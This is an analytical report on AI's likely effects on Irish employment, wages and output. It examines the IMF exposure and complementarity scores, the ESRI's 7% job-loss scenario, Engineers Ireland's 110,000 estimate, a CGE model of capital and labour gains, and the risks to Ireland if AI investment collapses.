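Ireland has a larger share of jobs exposed to AI than the average advanced economy but a smaller share at risk of replacement, so its extra exposure is all in work that AI may assist. At-risk jobs make up 48% of exposed jobs in Ireland and 55% in advanced economies as a whole.

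By the IMF's method, Ireland differs from the average mainly in the share of workers who might gain from AI. This weakens the claim that high exposure puts Irish workers in greater danger than workers elsewhere.

The three-point gap in at-risk jobs does not establish that Ireland is safer, because it is small and the country averages come from broad groups of occupations, while the Irish study used 323 separate ones. Using detailed occupations, Pizzinelli and colleagues found 29.7% of American workers and 32% of British workers in the at-risk group, close to the Irish study's 30%. With the broad groups, the at-risk share ranges from 25.9% to 46.1% across advanced economies. Ireland's share looks ordinary for a rich country, or a little lower.

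Education probably explains why so many exposed Irish jobs have high complementarity. Williamson and colleagues found that both exposure and complementarity rise with education in Ireland, and the Irish workforce has an unusually large share of graduates. In Britain, over half of graduates work in exposed jobs with high complementarity, compared with 17% of people who left school earliest. The shares in at-risk jobs are much closer, at 36% and 26%. Pizzinelli and colleagues found the same pattern for pay, with at-risk jobs spread fairly evenly between low and high earners and the jobs AI may help concentrated among the highest earners.

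### Where particular jobs fall

A chart in Hrynczuk's slides plots 17 Irish occupations by exposure and complementarity, among them barristers and judges, medical practitioners, accountants, telephone salespeople and IT operations technicians.

Judges are the IMF's standard example of an exposed job with high complementarity. AI can analyse legal texts, but Cazzaniga and colleagues think society is unlikely to let it decide cases on its own. Telephone salespeople are in the at-risk group, and so are laboratory technicians and accountants, according to RTÉ. IT operations technicians probably belong there too, since Cazzaniga and colleagues found that technicians generally have high exposure and low complementarity.

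Accountants presumably lose points on physical conditions and responsibility, because they work indoors, mostly at a desk, and are rarely responsible for anyone's health. Their score is surprising, since they train for years and answer for their mistakes, but training accounts for only a sixth of it.

Broad job categories are a poor guide to these scores. Doorley and colleagues give building trades supervisors a C-AIOE of 3.5 and financial accounts managers 5.5, although the international classification puts both among "technicians and associate professionals".

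Medical practitioners are difficult to classify because their complementarity is high but their exposure is close to the line between low and high. Pizzinelli and colleagues put surgeons in the low-exposure half in October 2023. Three months later, Cazzaniga and colleagues, a team that included all five of the earlier researchers, listed surgeons among the highly exposed. Surgeons are near the middle of the AIOE ranking, so a small change in how researchers match occupation codes could move them between the jobs that AI barely affects and those it may improve.

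### A doctor, a developer and a trainee

Part of what protects a doctor's job is law and custom, and these can change. Pizzinelli and colleagues allow for this with a weight, w, on the discount:

C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − w × (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ))

At w = 1 this is the original formula, and an oral surgeon's exposure falls by 47%. At w = 0.5, when people have become more willing to let AI work unsupervised, the discount is about 24%, and at w = 0 there is no discount. Using the same weight for every job is crude. Surgery also requires manual work, and changing the law won't make AI able to do it. For a doctor who mainly reads test results and prescribes drugs, the discount depends more on the rules about who may do those tasks. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that poor countries with few doctors may accept AI consultations sooner. Attitudes could also harden if the technology proves unreliable or the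 public turns against it.

Ireland's 33% and 30% figures would not reflect such a change, because the weight affects the size of every discount but not the order of the complementarity scores. The same occupations therefore stay above the median. For example, medicine would still count as a job with high complementarity even if Ireland licensed AI doctors.

AI can make software developers more productive and still reduce the number that companies hire. If AI lets each member of a ten-person team produce 50% more, seven people can do the work of ten. If customers respond to cheaper software by ordering 20% more of it, the firm needs eight developers. It needs all ten only if orders rise by 50%. The complementarity score doesn't measure how much more customers would buy. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity could reduce demand for some of the jobs they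 class as complementary.

AI may help the senior members of a profession without helping its trainees. The score applies to a whole occupation, so a trainee solicitor gets the same one as a partner, even though the partner argues with clients, makes the decisions and takes the blame, while the trainee checks documents and drafts routine letters. A separate score for trainees would be lower on responsibility, criticality and routine, and might well fall below the median.

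*The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*, the IMF's note for the September 2026 meeting in Dublin, warns that AI is taking over some of the routine tasks through which people have traditionally started their careers. If firms respond by recruiting fewer trainees, nobody loses an existing job, so this is not displacement in the strict sense, but the people they would have hired still lose out. The firms' partners might also struggle to find successors in ten years' time.

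### A shield is not the same as a benefit

The main objection to the complementarity score is that it is based on descriptions of jobs. Pizzinelli and colleagues inferred AI's likely effects from working conditions. They did not observe whether staff in workplaces that had adopted AI became more productive, earned more or lost their jobs. The AIOE has the same limit, and adding O*NET's work contexts does not remove it, because they also describe jobs rather than AI's effects on them.

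The score also measures less than the word "complementarity" suggests. Most of its components describe obstacles to replacing a person, such as the danger of errors, work outdoors or the need to meet people face to face. Cazzaniga and colleagues call this "shielding" and treat it as a sign of complementarity only when exposure is also high. Even in highly exposed jobs, these obstacles can prevent any use of AI. A hospital that fears a fatal mistake may forbid its doctors to use an AI tool, so they keep their jobs but gain nothing from the technology. The Irish 33% is better read as the share of jobs that are exposed but relatively hard to hand over to AI, whether or not the workers in them will benefit.

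Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 11 work contexts by their own judgement. They gave the six components equal weight because too little was known to justify other weights. When they left out one component at a time, they found that no single one had an excessive influence. The components are also fairly distinct, since the two strongest patterns in the data explain only about 65% of the variation. These are sensible checks on how they built the index, but they don't show whether it predicts who will lose work.

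Pizzinelli and colleagues also note that a worker who cannot use AI may lose out even in an occupation with high complementarity, and that the method leaves out new tasks and occupations that AI may create. The economists, who later helped write the study that produced the 40% figure, called the AIOE "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed, because it is a relative measure.

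The scores also don't account for firms moving tasks between countries, a limitation that is especially relevant to Ireland. Pizzinelli and colleagues point out that a foreign company could bring work home and give it to AI there. Many of Ireland's exposed office jobs are in multinationals, which could make that decision in California regardless of Irish law and custom.

The use of American job descriptions is another weakness. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) found that the tasks people do in the same occupation differ greatly between countries. This is probably a small problem for Ireland, because Irish offices are more like American ones than offices in poor countries are. But the study also found that exposure in rich countries had risen because tasks changed within occupations, which a score based on a fixed job description would miss.

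### Does the score predict who loses out?

If the complementarity score works, then among equally exposed jobs, those with high scores should have done better since AI tools spread. The evidence so far only partly supports this.

Doorley and colleagues cite studies of programming, writing, customer support and taxi driving in which AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers. The complementarity score is higher for jobs that require long training, which would suggest that less skilled workers benefit less. Pizzinelli and colleagues use telephone support staff as an example of people whose routine work software could take over, yet AI has helped some of these workers do the job better. Their jobs may still be at risk, as with the software developers, because a call centre whose staff each handle more calls may need fewer of them.

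Employment figures offer more support for the score. The Irish finance department reported in early 2026 that AI's "most visible effects" were among recent graduates in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, as the score would predict, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers ‘most exposed’ to AI impact on jobs* (2026). But the American research that the department cited compares workers by exposure rather than complementarity. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since the release of ChatGPT, while employment of more experienced people in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

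A single score for each occupation cannot explain that difference. Irish technology firms show a similar divide by age. GMA Network reported that their employment of people under 30 fell by 20% between 2023 and 2025, while their employment of people aged 30 to 59 grew by 12%. Experience seems to protect workers in a way that job descriptions do not capture.

The finance department has also grouped Irish sectors by their risk from AI. GMA Network reports that employment grew between 2023 and 2025 by about 4% in the at-risk sectors, 4.5% in the medium-risk ones and 6.25% in the low-risk ones. Hrynczuk's slides from May 2026, which cover a slightly later period, give 1.5%, 6.6% and 5.0%. The at-risk sectors grew most slowly in both sets of figures, as the grouping would suggest, but in the later set the medium-risk sectors grew faster than the low-risk ones.

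This is a weak test of complementarity because it compares whole sectors, which puts a bank's clerks in the same category as its senior managers. Technology and finance also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. A better test would compare high- and low-complementarity occupations with the same exposure, among workers of similar age and education. If the test didn't match workers this way, the complementarity score could appear to work simply because graduates, who tend to be in high-complementarity jobs, usually find it easier to stay employed.

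There is even less evidence on wages. Doorley and colleagues found no broad consensus on how AI affects pay, and little research that isolates its effect from other factors.

They still used the score to decide which Irish workers would lose their jobs in a simulation. They took a total for job losses from an American estimate by Briggs and Kodnani and spread it across occupations according to the C-AIOE and the number of workers in each. Pizzinelli and colleagues had tried to reproduce Briggs and Kodnani's exposure measure and found that it was negatively correlated with the AIOE, although they lacked the original data and advised caution. If that finding is right, the simulation uses one measure to set the number of lost jobs and another, which ranks occupations quite differently, to decide where those losses fall.

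## How many Irish jobs could be lost

In 2026 two Irish organisations published figures for how many jobs AI could eliminate. In April a study by the ESRI, working with the Department of Finance, used a scenario in which 7% of current jobs disappear, or about 200,000. In July Engineers Ireland, the professional body for engineers, said that around 110,000 jobs may be vulnerable to automation. The ESRI took its 7% from a 2023 estimate for the United States, and Engineers Ireland said that its figure holds only if other people's estimates are right, so neither figure is a forecast.

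### What counts as displacement

Displacement is the loss of an existing job because AI does its work. If an insurance company lets 20 of its 50 claims handlers go because software now settles the simple claims, it has displaced 20 people, even if they find other work within a week.

All 50 handlers were exposed to AI before the company bought any, and the 30 who remain still are. Their work has probably changed too, since they now spend the day on disputed claims. Estimates of this kind of change within a job tend to be large. Ibec, which represents Irish businesses, reported in *Ireland risks failing to capitalise on multi-billion euro AI opportunity* (2026) that 64% of roles will require significant reskilling. This is a different measure from the 63% of jobs that are exposed. Ibec was counting roles that will need new skills, and people can learn them and keep their jobs.

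The net change in employment also includes the jobs that employers create. According to the Central Statistics Office's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 3 2026* (2026), 2,884,100 people were in work in Ireland, about 59,000 (2.1%) more than a year earlier. If AI displaced 200,000 people evenly over five years, that would be 40,000 a year. If the economy otherwise kept adding 59,000 jobs a year, total employment would still rise by 19,000 a year, so a rising total doesn't rule out displacement.

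### From an exposed job to a lost one

To estimate job losses from exposure, researchers have to make assumptions about how much of the work AI can take over, how many employers will adopt it in the period, whether it will cost less than staff, and whether cheaper output will attract more customers.

In an example with invented numbers, AI can do most of the work in 600 of 1,000 exposed jobs. Half of the employers adopt it within five years, which leaves 300 jobs at risk. It saves money in two-thirds of those cases, so 200 are still at risk. Lower prices bring in enough business to save a quarter of these, so 150 people lose their jobs.

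Each assumption could also be somewhat less favourable to workers. If AI can do most of the work in 800 jobs, three-quarters of employers adopt it, it is cost-effective in 80% of cases, and extra demand saves only a tenth of the jobs that would otherwise be lost, the loss is 432 jobs. That is almost three times as many as before, although none of the changes is far-fetched.

Researchers don't know any of these numbers well. For the first, Doorley and colleagues in the ESRI study cite American research by Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated that workers could do about 15% of their tasks much faster with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top of the model. Speeding up a task also falls far short of automating it completely.

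Adoption is just as uncertain. The government wants 75% of Irish enterprises to use AI by 2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *Adoption of AI will see Irish job losses*. Smyth put the share at about 15% in 2024. Even if the government reaches that target, many of those firms may use AI only to draft emails. Cost matters most for small employers. A firm whose only bookkeeper also answers the phone can't save half a salary by automating half of the bookkeeping.

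### Where the 7% comes from

Doorley and colleagues studied household incomes, with job losses as one input. They used scenarios because there is little evidence on how AI affects employment and pay.

In the central scenario, employment falls by 7%, wages rise by 2.6% for people who keep their jobs, and the return on savings and investments rises by 0.4 percentage points. The first two numbers come from Briggs and Kodnani, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, who estimated in 2023 that AI could substitute for 7% of American employment. They assumed that AI would eliminate every job in which it could automate at least half of the tasks, and no others.

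The scenario does not specify when the job losses would happen. Doorley and colleagues refer to the "short to medium term", and measure incomes one year after the losses, whenever those occur.

They call this scenario "central" but also say that it "could be considered an upper bound", because the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated employment effects of only 0.9 to 1.1%. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. They also tested losses of up to 10%. The 7% is best understood as a severe but plausible case for testing the tax and welfare system.

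### Which workers lose their jobs in the study

The study divides the 7% among 39 groups of occupations using the C-AIOE, the exposure index adjusted for complementarity. A group with twice the average score loses twice the average share of its jobs:

Share of jobs lostₗ = 7% × C-AIOEₗ ÷ average C-AIOE

Here l is the occupational group, and the average gives more weight to larger groups. General and keyboard clerks score 3.83, compared with an average of about 1.5, so they lose 18% of their jobs.

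The table gives the study's results for some of the groups. Its last column multiplies the share lost by the study's own employment figures.

| Occupational group | Share of jobs lost | Workers | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 18.0% | 15,000 | 2,700 |
| Customer services clerks | 14.6% | 56,000 | 8,200 |
| ICT professionals | 13.7% | 65,000 | 8,900 |
| Business and administration associate professionals | 11.7% | 145,000 | 17,000 |
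| Business and administration professionals | 11.4% | 155,000 | 17,700 |
| Sales workers | 9.0% | 118,000 | 10,600 |
| Teaching professionals | 5.3% | 113,000 | 6,000 |
| Building workers, except electricians | 0.6% | 74,000 | 400 |
| Health professionals | 0.0% | 103,000 | 0 |

The Journal's *One in 14 Irish jobs could be taken by AI soon* highlighted that 18% of keyboard clerks' jobs could be lost, but there are so few keyboard clerks that they account for only about 2% of the potential losses. The two business and administration groups account for almost a quarter.

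The estimate of no job losses for health professionals results from how the researchers scaled the scores. Before dividing up the losses, they shifted all the scores so that the lowest became zero. Health professionals had the lowest score, but any group in that position would have shown no losses. With the unshifted scores, which run from 3.73 to 5.67, the same formula gives losses of about 6% for health professionals and 9% for keyboard clerks. The index has no natural zero, so neither version is more correct. The ranking of the groups is meaningful, but the size of the gaps between their estimated losses depends heavily on this choice.

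The ranking also has some odd results. Street sellers come second, losing 17.3% of their jobs, ahead of every group of technology workers. Ireland has so few of them that the study's table rounds their number to zero, so this hardly affects the totals, but it gives some reason to doubt the index.

Doorley and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone in a group as equally exposed is a strong assumption. They repeated the analysis with the 2021 index by Tolan and colleagues and found a very similar pattern of income losses. This supports their findings about who would lose out, but it doesn't test how many people would, because both versions start from 7%.

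### What happens to household incomes

To calculate the effect on incomes, Doorley and colleagues used SWITCH, the ESRI's model of the Irish tax and welfare system, with household survey data from 2022 and the tax and welfare rules of 2025. They selected workers at random within each occupational group to lose their jobs and averaged the results of 50 draws. They assumed that, when incomes were measured, these workers had been unemployed for more than nine months, had used up the benefits they earned through social insurance contributions, and had not found another job.

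The losses fall mostly on better-off households. In the researchers' estimates, 0.7% of people in the poorest tenth of the population by household income lose a job, compared with more than 5% in each of the two richest tenths. Earlier waves of automation mainly hurt less educated workers, whereas exposure to AI rises with education and pay.

This gap exists partly because poorer households contain fewer people with jobs to lose. To check for this, Doorley and colleagues modelled a scenario in which every occupation lost the same share of jobs. High-income households lost less in that scenario than in the central one, so their occupations also explain part of the gap.

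High-income households can include low-paid workers, however, such as a clerk married to a surgeon. Customer services clerks have a median salary of about €27,000 and lose more than twice the average share of their jobs.

Wages rise by between 2.2 and 2.8% for those who keep their jobs, depending on the income group, but this does not make up for the average loss. The study's inputs largely determine this result. If 100 people earn the same and seven lose their jobs, total pay falls by 7%. A 2.6% rise for the other 93 restores only 2.4 points of that. They would need a rise of about 7.5% for total pay to break even. With Acemoglu's job losses of around 1% and the same pay rise, total pay would increase.

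Before changes in taxes and benefits, the net loss from wages and investment income ranges from about 1% of disposable income for the poorest tenth of households to 6% for the second-richest tenth. The richest tenth loses slightly less because it owns most of the capital. Lower taxes and higher welfare payments offset almost all of the loss for the poorest fifth and about half of it for the richest households.

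The Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, rises by between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points across the scenarios, even though the rich lose most on average. For example, an accountant who loses their job drops to the bottom of the income distribution, while their former colleagues get a raise. The averages for each income group don't show this because they leave the accountant in the group where they started.

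Doorley and colleagues ran 50 scenarios with different combinations of job losses and wage gains. Government revenue from income tax and social insurance, minus welfare spending, falls by almost a quarter in the worst scenario and rises by 14% in the best.

Press coverage made the 7% figure sound more certain than it was. The Journal wrote that the ESRI had "estimated" it, and the Irish Examiner wrote in its headline that AI adoption "will" bring job losses. In the ESRI's press release, *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, Doorley called the effect of AI on the labour market "still highly uncertain".

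### The 110,000 jobs

The other estimate comes from a report called *Engineering and AI*, which the Irish Times covered on 3 July 2026 in *Clerical and high-tech workers most at risk from AI growth, study finds*. In its announcement, *73% of Irish adults worried about AI-led job losses*, Engineers Ireland described around 110,000 jobs as "vulnerable to automation by AI" over the short to medium term if existing domestic and international estimates are right. It considers clerical and information technology jobs most at risk.

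The announcement does not define "vulnerable", name the estimates or explain the calculation. The figure equals 3.8% of current employment, which is between Acemoglu's 1% and Briggs and Kodnani's 7%, so Engineers Ireland may have combined several sources. It can't be the ESRI's 7% applied to all Irish jobs, which would give about 200,000. Because the method can't be checked, the figure adds little to the ESRI study, and the two may not be independent, since the "domestic" estimates could well include the ESRI's.

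Engineers Ireland did not treat mass job losses as settled. It said the evidence that AI is raising productivity in industry was weak, and cited American research in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity.

### The headline figures, in people

The table applies each percentage to the 2,884,100 people in work in the third quarter of 2026.

| Figure | People | What it counts |
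|---|---|---|
| 40% "affected" | 1,154,000 | The worldwide share of workers in highly exposed occupations, applied to Ireland. It includes people AI may help. |
| 63% exposed | 1,817,000 | The Irish share of jobs in highly exposed occupations. It also includes people AI may help. |
| 30% exposed with low complementarity | 865,000 | The part of the 63% in which AI could replace workers. It does not estimate how many it will replace. |
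| 7% displaced | 202,000 | Jobs lost in the ESRI scenario, before anyone finds new work. |
| 110,000 vulnerable | 110,000 | Jobs open to automation if the estimates behind the figure are right. It equals 3.8% of employment. |

The conversion assumes that the mix of occupations hasn't changed since the researchers collected their data. The Department of Finance's count for the 30% was lower, just over 800,000, because fewer people were in work then.

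Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things. All 865,000 people in the third row are also among the 1.8 million in the second. The 202,000 job losses are not all among the 865,000, because the ESRI study includes losses in almost every occupation, even building. If they were, just under one in four of the at-risk workers would lose their jobs.

The last two rows do conflict, since both concern jobs that AI might eliminate over the same vague period. The number of vulnerable jobs should, if anything, be higher than the number lost, but here it is about half that number.

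The Central Statistics Office counted 150,700 unemployed people in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of the labour force. Adding the 202,000 people displaced in the ESRI scenario would raise the unemployment rate to 11.6%, assuming again that none of them found work.

### Why the losses could be larger

Briggs and Kodnani published their estimate in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The exposure index used to spread the losses across occupations dates from 2021. AI systems can now complete tasks that earlier systems could not, as METR's results on software tasks show.

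The method counts a job as lost once AI can do a set share of its tasks, so estimated losses could rise much faster than AI's abilities. If AI improved from doing 40% of the tasks in a large number of office jobs to doing 55%, the count would go from none of those jobs to all of them. Nobody seems to have redone the Irish calculation with current models.

Workers have also taken up AI quickly. The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026) reported that about a third of Irish workers use AI in their jobs, and that almost half of those use it every day. That is roughly 950,000 people, including well over 400,000 daily users. The Department of Enterprise's *Ireland’s labour market emerges as a global front runner* reported that the government's expert group on skills found AI spreading rapidly across the economy, but warned that the spread was uneven. Neither finding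 shows that employers are replacing workers, and the expert group's main evidence was growth in AI jobs. But slow adoption is a weaker reason to expect small job losses than it was in 2024.

Displacement also excludes people whom firms never hire. The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026) took its 16% figure from a regular survey of the Irish labour market, although AI may not explain the whole drop.

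Doorley and colleagues say their figures could also be too low because the simulation leaves out the effects of reduced spending. People who lose well-paid jobs spend less, so shop and restaurant workers could lose their jobs too.

### Why the losses could be smaller

Acemoglu's estimate, applied to Ireland, would mean the loss of 26,000 to 32,000 jobs, about a seventh of the ESRI figure. Few Irish employers seem to have replaced whole jobs with AI so far. The Irish Times' *Almost half of Irish workers ‘worry about AI taking their jobs’* (2026) reported a survey by the agency FRS Recruitment in which only a small fraction of firms had used AI to replace roles fully. However, a firm that used AI to cut a team from ten people to eight could truthfully say it had not fully replaced any role.

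A Trinity College Dublin team led by Taha Yasseri came to a similar conclusion. *AI is reshaping workplace, not replacing jobs, new research finds* (2026) reports that the biggest changes were in tasks and workflows, and that AI was increasingly supporting workers. A technology industry training network commissioned the study, and Yasseri's professorship is named after Workday, which sells software for managing staff. The sponsors had an interest in good news, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

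All of this evidence is about what employers had done by the summer of 2026. It is strong evidence against a loss of 200,000 jobs within a year or so, but a much weaker guide to losses by 2030, because firms usually take several years to reorganise around a new technology, and the AI they will be using by then does not exist yet.

The other argument for smaller losses is that AI will create jobs. The Department of Finance cites research by the economist David Autor showing that 60% of current jobs in the United States did not exist in the 1940s. It also cites a World Economic Forum projection of 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030. Doorley and colleagues agree that AI is likely to create new occupations, and note that similar past technological shifts did not lead to long-term unemployment. Their simulation leaves out new occupations and re-employment, so it probably overstates how many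 people would still be out of work after several years.

New jobs don't reduce displacement, though. If a bank automates 500 clerical jobs and a software company hires 500 engineers, net employment is unchanged, but 500 clerks have lost their jobs and few can become engineers. The jobs in Autor's comparison also took about eighty years to appear. Doorley and colleagues expect older workers and people with less education to find the change hardest. They suggest training some displaced workers for trades with labour shortages, such as construction.

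## Effects on Irish output, wages and profits

If AI lets companies do the same work with fewer people, the savings go into higher wages, larger profits or lower prices. Khabbazan estimated these gains for Ireland in the IMF Selected Issues paper that accompanies the June 2026 staff report. In the most optimistic variant, AI raises Irish output by about 10%, and income from capital grows twice as fast as income from work. The model assumes that everyone stays employed, so it can't be used to test the warning about jobs.

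Ireland also depends heavily on the companies building AI, so it could lose jobs if the technology falls short of investors' expectations as well as if it succeeds.

### How the model works

Khabbazan used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that describes a whole economy: what each industry buys from the others, how many workers and how much capital it uses, what households spend, and what the economy imports and exports. "Equilibrium" means that prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand in every market, including the labour market. The economist adjusts the model until it reproduces the data for a real year, changes one thing, and solves the equations again. The estimated effect is the difference between the two solutions.

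This version has 44 sectors and eight regions, including Ireland, and starts from 2025. Workers and capital can move between sectors within a country.

The model treats AI as a productivity gain that requires no spending on software or training. A sector with a 5% gain can produce 5% more with the same staff and equipment. Khabbazan set a gain for each sector in each region, drawing on two 2025 studies of AI exposure and adoption, one by Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF and one by the OECD. The largest gains go to sectors that rely on knowledge and data, so the concentration of such work that makes Ireland "exposed" also makes it likely to benefit. Low, medium and high variants allow for uncertainty about how fast and how widely AI will spread. Productivity rises in other countries too, so Irish exporters face rivals whose costs are also falling.

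The size of the productivity gain is therefore an assumption. The model estimates how that gain affects which sectors grow, where people work and who receives the income.

It compares two settled states of the economy, one without the AI gains and one after everyone has fully adjusted to them. It doesn't show how the economy would move from one to the other, or when. A 10% gain means output ends up 10% higher than it otherwise would. Spread over ten years, that would add about one percentage point to annual growth, and over twenty years about half a point.

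### Twice as much for capital as for labour

The table gives the main results as changes from the 2025 starting point.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | +2.5% | +6.9% | +10.1% |
| Real exports | +2.7% | +7.5% | +11.1% |
| Labour income | +1.4% | +3.7% | +5.2% |
| Capital income | +2.7% | +7.2% | +10.4% |
| Tax revenue | +3.6% | +9.6% | +13.9% |
| Employment in pharmaceuticals | −1.8% | −4.9% | −7.1% |

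The low variant equals roughly one year of growth at the pace the IMF expects for Ireland around 2030, and the high variant a little over four years. Either gain would be useful, but both are smaller than the 12.3% rise in Irish GDP in 2025. IMF staff note that such swings come mostly from multinationals and do not produce comparable changes in employment or national income. A 10% rise in GDP could likewise raise the incomes of people living in Ireland by much less than 10%.

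Workers gain in every variant. Since nobody loses work, the 5.2% rise in labour income in the high variant is also a 5.2% rise in average pay. Consumer prices also fall slightly. But owners of capital gain about twice as much as workers. In a hypothetical economy where workers and owners each start with €50 of every €100 of income, the high variant would give workers €52.60 and owners €55.20. The workers' share would fall from 50% to 48.8%, and they would receive a third of the additional income.

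The two-to-one ratio appears in all three variants, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the variants use the same equations and data on Irish industry and differ only in the size of the productivity gains.

The model may misjudge the split between capital and labour because it leaves out two things that would have opposite effects. The first is the build-up of new AI capital. High profits attract investment, which would bring the return on capital back down and give workers more equipment to work with, raising their pay. On that count, the model exaggerates the shift towards capital. The second is unemployment. People who are afraid of losing their jobs tend to accept smaller pay rises, so the shift could be larger than the model suggests.

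### How a sector can produce more with fewer workers

Suppose 100 consultants write 100 reports a month, and AI lets each of them write 15% more. The firm then needs only 87 consultants to write 100 reports. Because each report costs less to produce, the firm cuts its price, and customers order 109 a month. Writing those takes 95 consultants, so the firm employs five fewer people even though its output has risen by 9%.

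These are roughly the model's results for professional, scientific and technical services. The next table shows the high-variant results for that sector and some others. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Sector | Output | Employment | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +30.5% | +19.3% | +9.4% |
| Hotels and restaurants | +20.1% | +14.6% | +4.7% |
| Wholesale and retail | +19.0% | +7.8% | +10.3% |
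| Finance and insurance | +18.1% | +1.8% | +16.0% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +8.8% | −5.2% | +14.7% |
| Health and social work | +6.1% | −2.6% | +8.9% |
| Public administration and defence | +2.8% | −5.3% | +8.5% |
| Construction | +1.2% | −5.1% | +6.6% |
| Pharmaceuticals | +0.4% | −7.1% | +8.1% |

Output per worker rises by similar amounts in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, but employment rises only in chemicals. This is because chemical companies sell 30% more and need extra workers to produce it, while drug companies sell almost the same amount as before. Khabbazan attributes the fall in pharmaceutical employment to productivity gains in an industry that relies mainly on capital, but flat sales are the other half of the explanation.

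Pharmaceuticals employ about 2.5% of Irish workers, or some 72,000 people, so the modelled fall in the sector's employment amounts to about 1,300 jobs in the low variant and 5,000 in the high one.

The exposure index does not predict which sectors lose workers in the model. Finance employment rises slightly, although almost everyone in the sector works in a highly exposed occupation. Builders are among the least exposed workers in the country, but construction loses 5% of its staff. Because the total number of workers is fixed, if chemical plants and hotels take on more people, other sectors must shrink, whether or not AI can do any of their work. A fall in a sector's employment therefore does not necessarily mean that AI has displaced its workers.

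The model also has no separate sector for software. It has sectors for telecommunications and for computers and electronics, but it groups programmers, who are at the centre of the Irish debate, into a broader category.

### Whose profits?

In the high variant, Irish household consumption rises by 29%, nearly three times the rise in GDP. Forecasters do not expect AI to raise consumption that much, and the result shows that the model differs greatly from the actual Irish economy.

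In the model, all income from Irish production, including the profits of multinationals, goes to a single household that represents the whole population. The same household receives tax revenue as a lump sum. Across Khabbazan's AI and carbon-pricing scenarios, GDP always changes by about a third as much as consumption. This suggests that government purchases and investment stay fixed, and that household spending, about a third of GDP, accounts for the entire gain.

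Much of the profit leaves Ireland, which keeps the wages and the corporation tax. According to the IMF staff report, income flowing out of Ireland in 2025 exceeded income flowing in by about €200 billion, or 31% of GDP. The staff also note that much of the value added in pharmaceuticals goes to parent companies abroad.

This also affects the employment results. Hotels and restaurants take on 15% more staff because the household has much more to spend. They would hire fewer people if a large part of the extra profit went to shareholders in the United States. Construction and public administration lose workers, partly because the state and investors buy nothing extra. A government with 14% more tax revenue would probably spend some of it on housing and hospitals, which would keep builders and nurses in work. The sector figures are best treated as illustrations of how the adjustment could go.

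When profits grow faster than wages in Ireland, a large share of the gain goes abroad because foreign investors own much of the corporate sector. Irish residents benefit mainly through tax. In the United States, more of the gain goes to domestic shareholders, some of whom are also workers with pension funds.

### Full employment by assumption

Khabbazan's model leaves out displacement and unemployment, so a technician who leaves a drug factory is employed elsewhere in the new equilibrium, perhaps in a chemical plant or a hotel. The model does not account for months on welfare, retraining, or whether the technician can do the new job or lives near it.

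The paper would report full employment even if AI could do half of the work in every Dublin office, so it offers no evidence for or against the warning that AI could replace workers.

The ESRI study by Doorley and colleagues makes the opposite assumption, that nobody who loses a job has found another by the time the researchers measure incomes. Total pay falls by about 4.6% in its central scenario, whereas it rises by between 1.4% and 5.2% in Khabbazan's model. The studies also use different inputs, but their treatment of displaced workers explains much of the difference. The actual change in total pay probably lies between these estimates and depends on how quickly people find new work and at what wage, which neither study estimates.

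The model suggests that owners could gain more than workers without mass unemployment, since this happens in the model even when everyone has a job. A productivity boom might also involve movement between sectors. In the high variant, several Irish sectors would shrink or grow by 5 to 20%, and Khabbazan concludes that Ireland would need retraining and better matching of workers to vacancies to manage this.

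The estimates of AI's productivity effects are based on two studies from 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since. That may make the high variant more plausible than it was when Khabbazan chose it, although companies still have to adopt the systems before output rises.

### If AI disappoints investors

All three variants assume that AI pays off to some degree. The IMF staff's table of risks also includes a "disorderly AI correction", in which investors stop believing that it will. The staff already considered share prices in parts of the market "stretched". They expect that a crash would lead companies to cut investment, make shareholders feel poorer and spend less, and make borrowing harder around the world. They rate the likely impact on Ireland as medium to high.

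The Irish Times' *Ireland would suffer most from AI bust* (2025) reported a similar assessment from the ESRI in December 2025. Conor O'Toole, who co-wrote the institute's *Quarterly Economic Commentary, Winter 2025* (Barrett, O'Toole and O'Shea, 2025), said the risk was larger for Ireland than for any other economy outside the United States. American firms had put more than $350 billion into AI in a year, and seven technology companies accounted for most of the rise in American share prices. Several of the biggest spenders have major operations in Ireland. O'Toole argued that if their profits fell, they might cut back worldwide, and Ireland would lose jobs, output and corporation tax at the same time.

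The argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on Irish people owning AI shares. The main danger to Ireland comes through employers and the tax they pay, and few Irish people have much money in the stock market. The Irish Examiner's *'Disorderly correction' to AI-fuelled surge in US stocks*, on a warning from the Central Bank of Ireland, noted that Irish households hold most of their wealth in housing, which makes them less exposed to financial markets than households elsewhere. The IMF staff also found that investment funds based in Dublin have limited, though growing, links with the domestic economy.

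The Central Bank was also concerned that AI companies were borrowing more to pay for their investments. Borrowing is riskier for the financial system than raising money from shareholders, because lenders have to be repaid even when a project fails. Share prices of technology companies that had yet to make a profit had doubled within months, which the bank's Mr Cassidy compared to the dotcom bubble.

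A bust would also reduce the investment that has been supporting Irish growth. Robert Kelly, the Central Bank's chief economist, said that exceptionally strong business investment, particularly in AI and data centres, had helped to raise the bank's forecast for domestic growth in 2026 to 3.3%. The Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'* quoted the Department of Finance as saying that companies had probably imported much of the equipment and that data centres would directly create few jobs. If the investment stopped, the growth figures would probably fall by more than employment.

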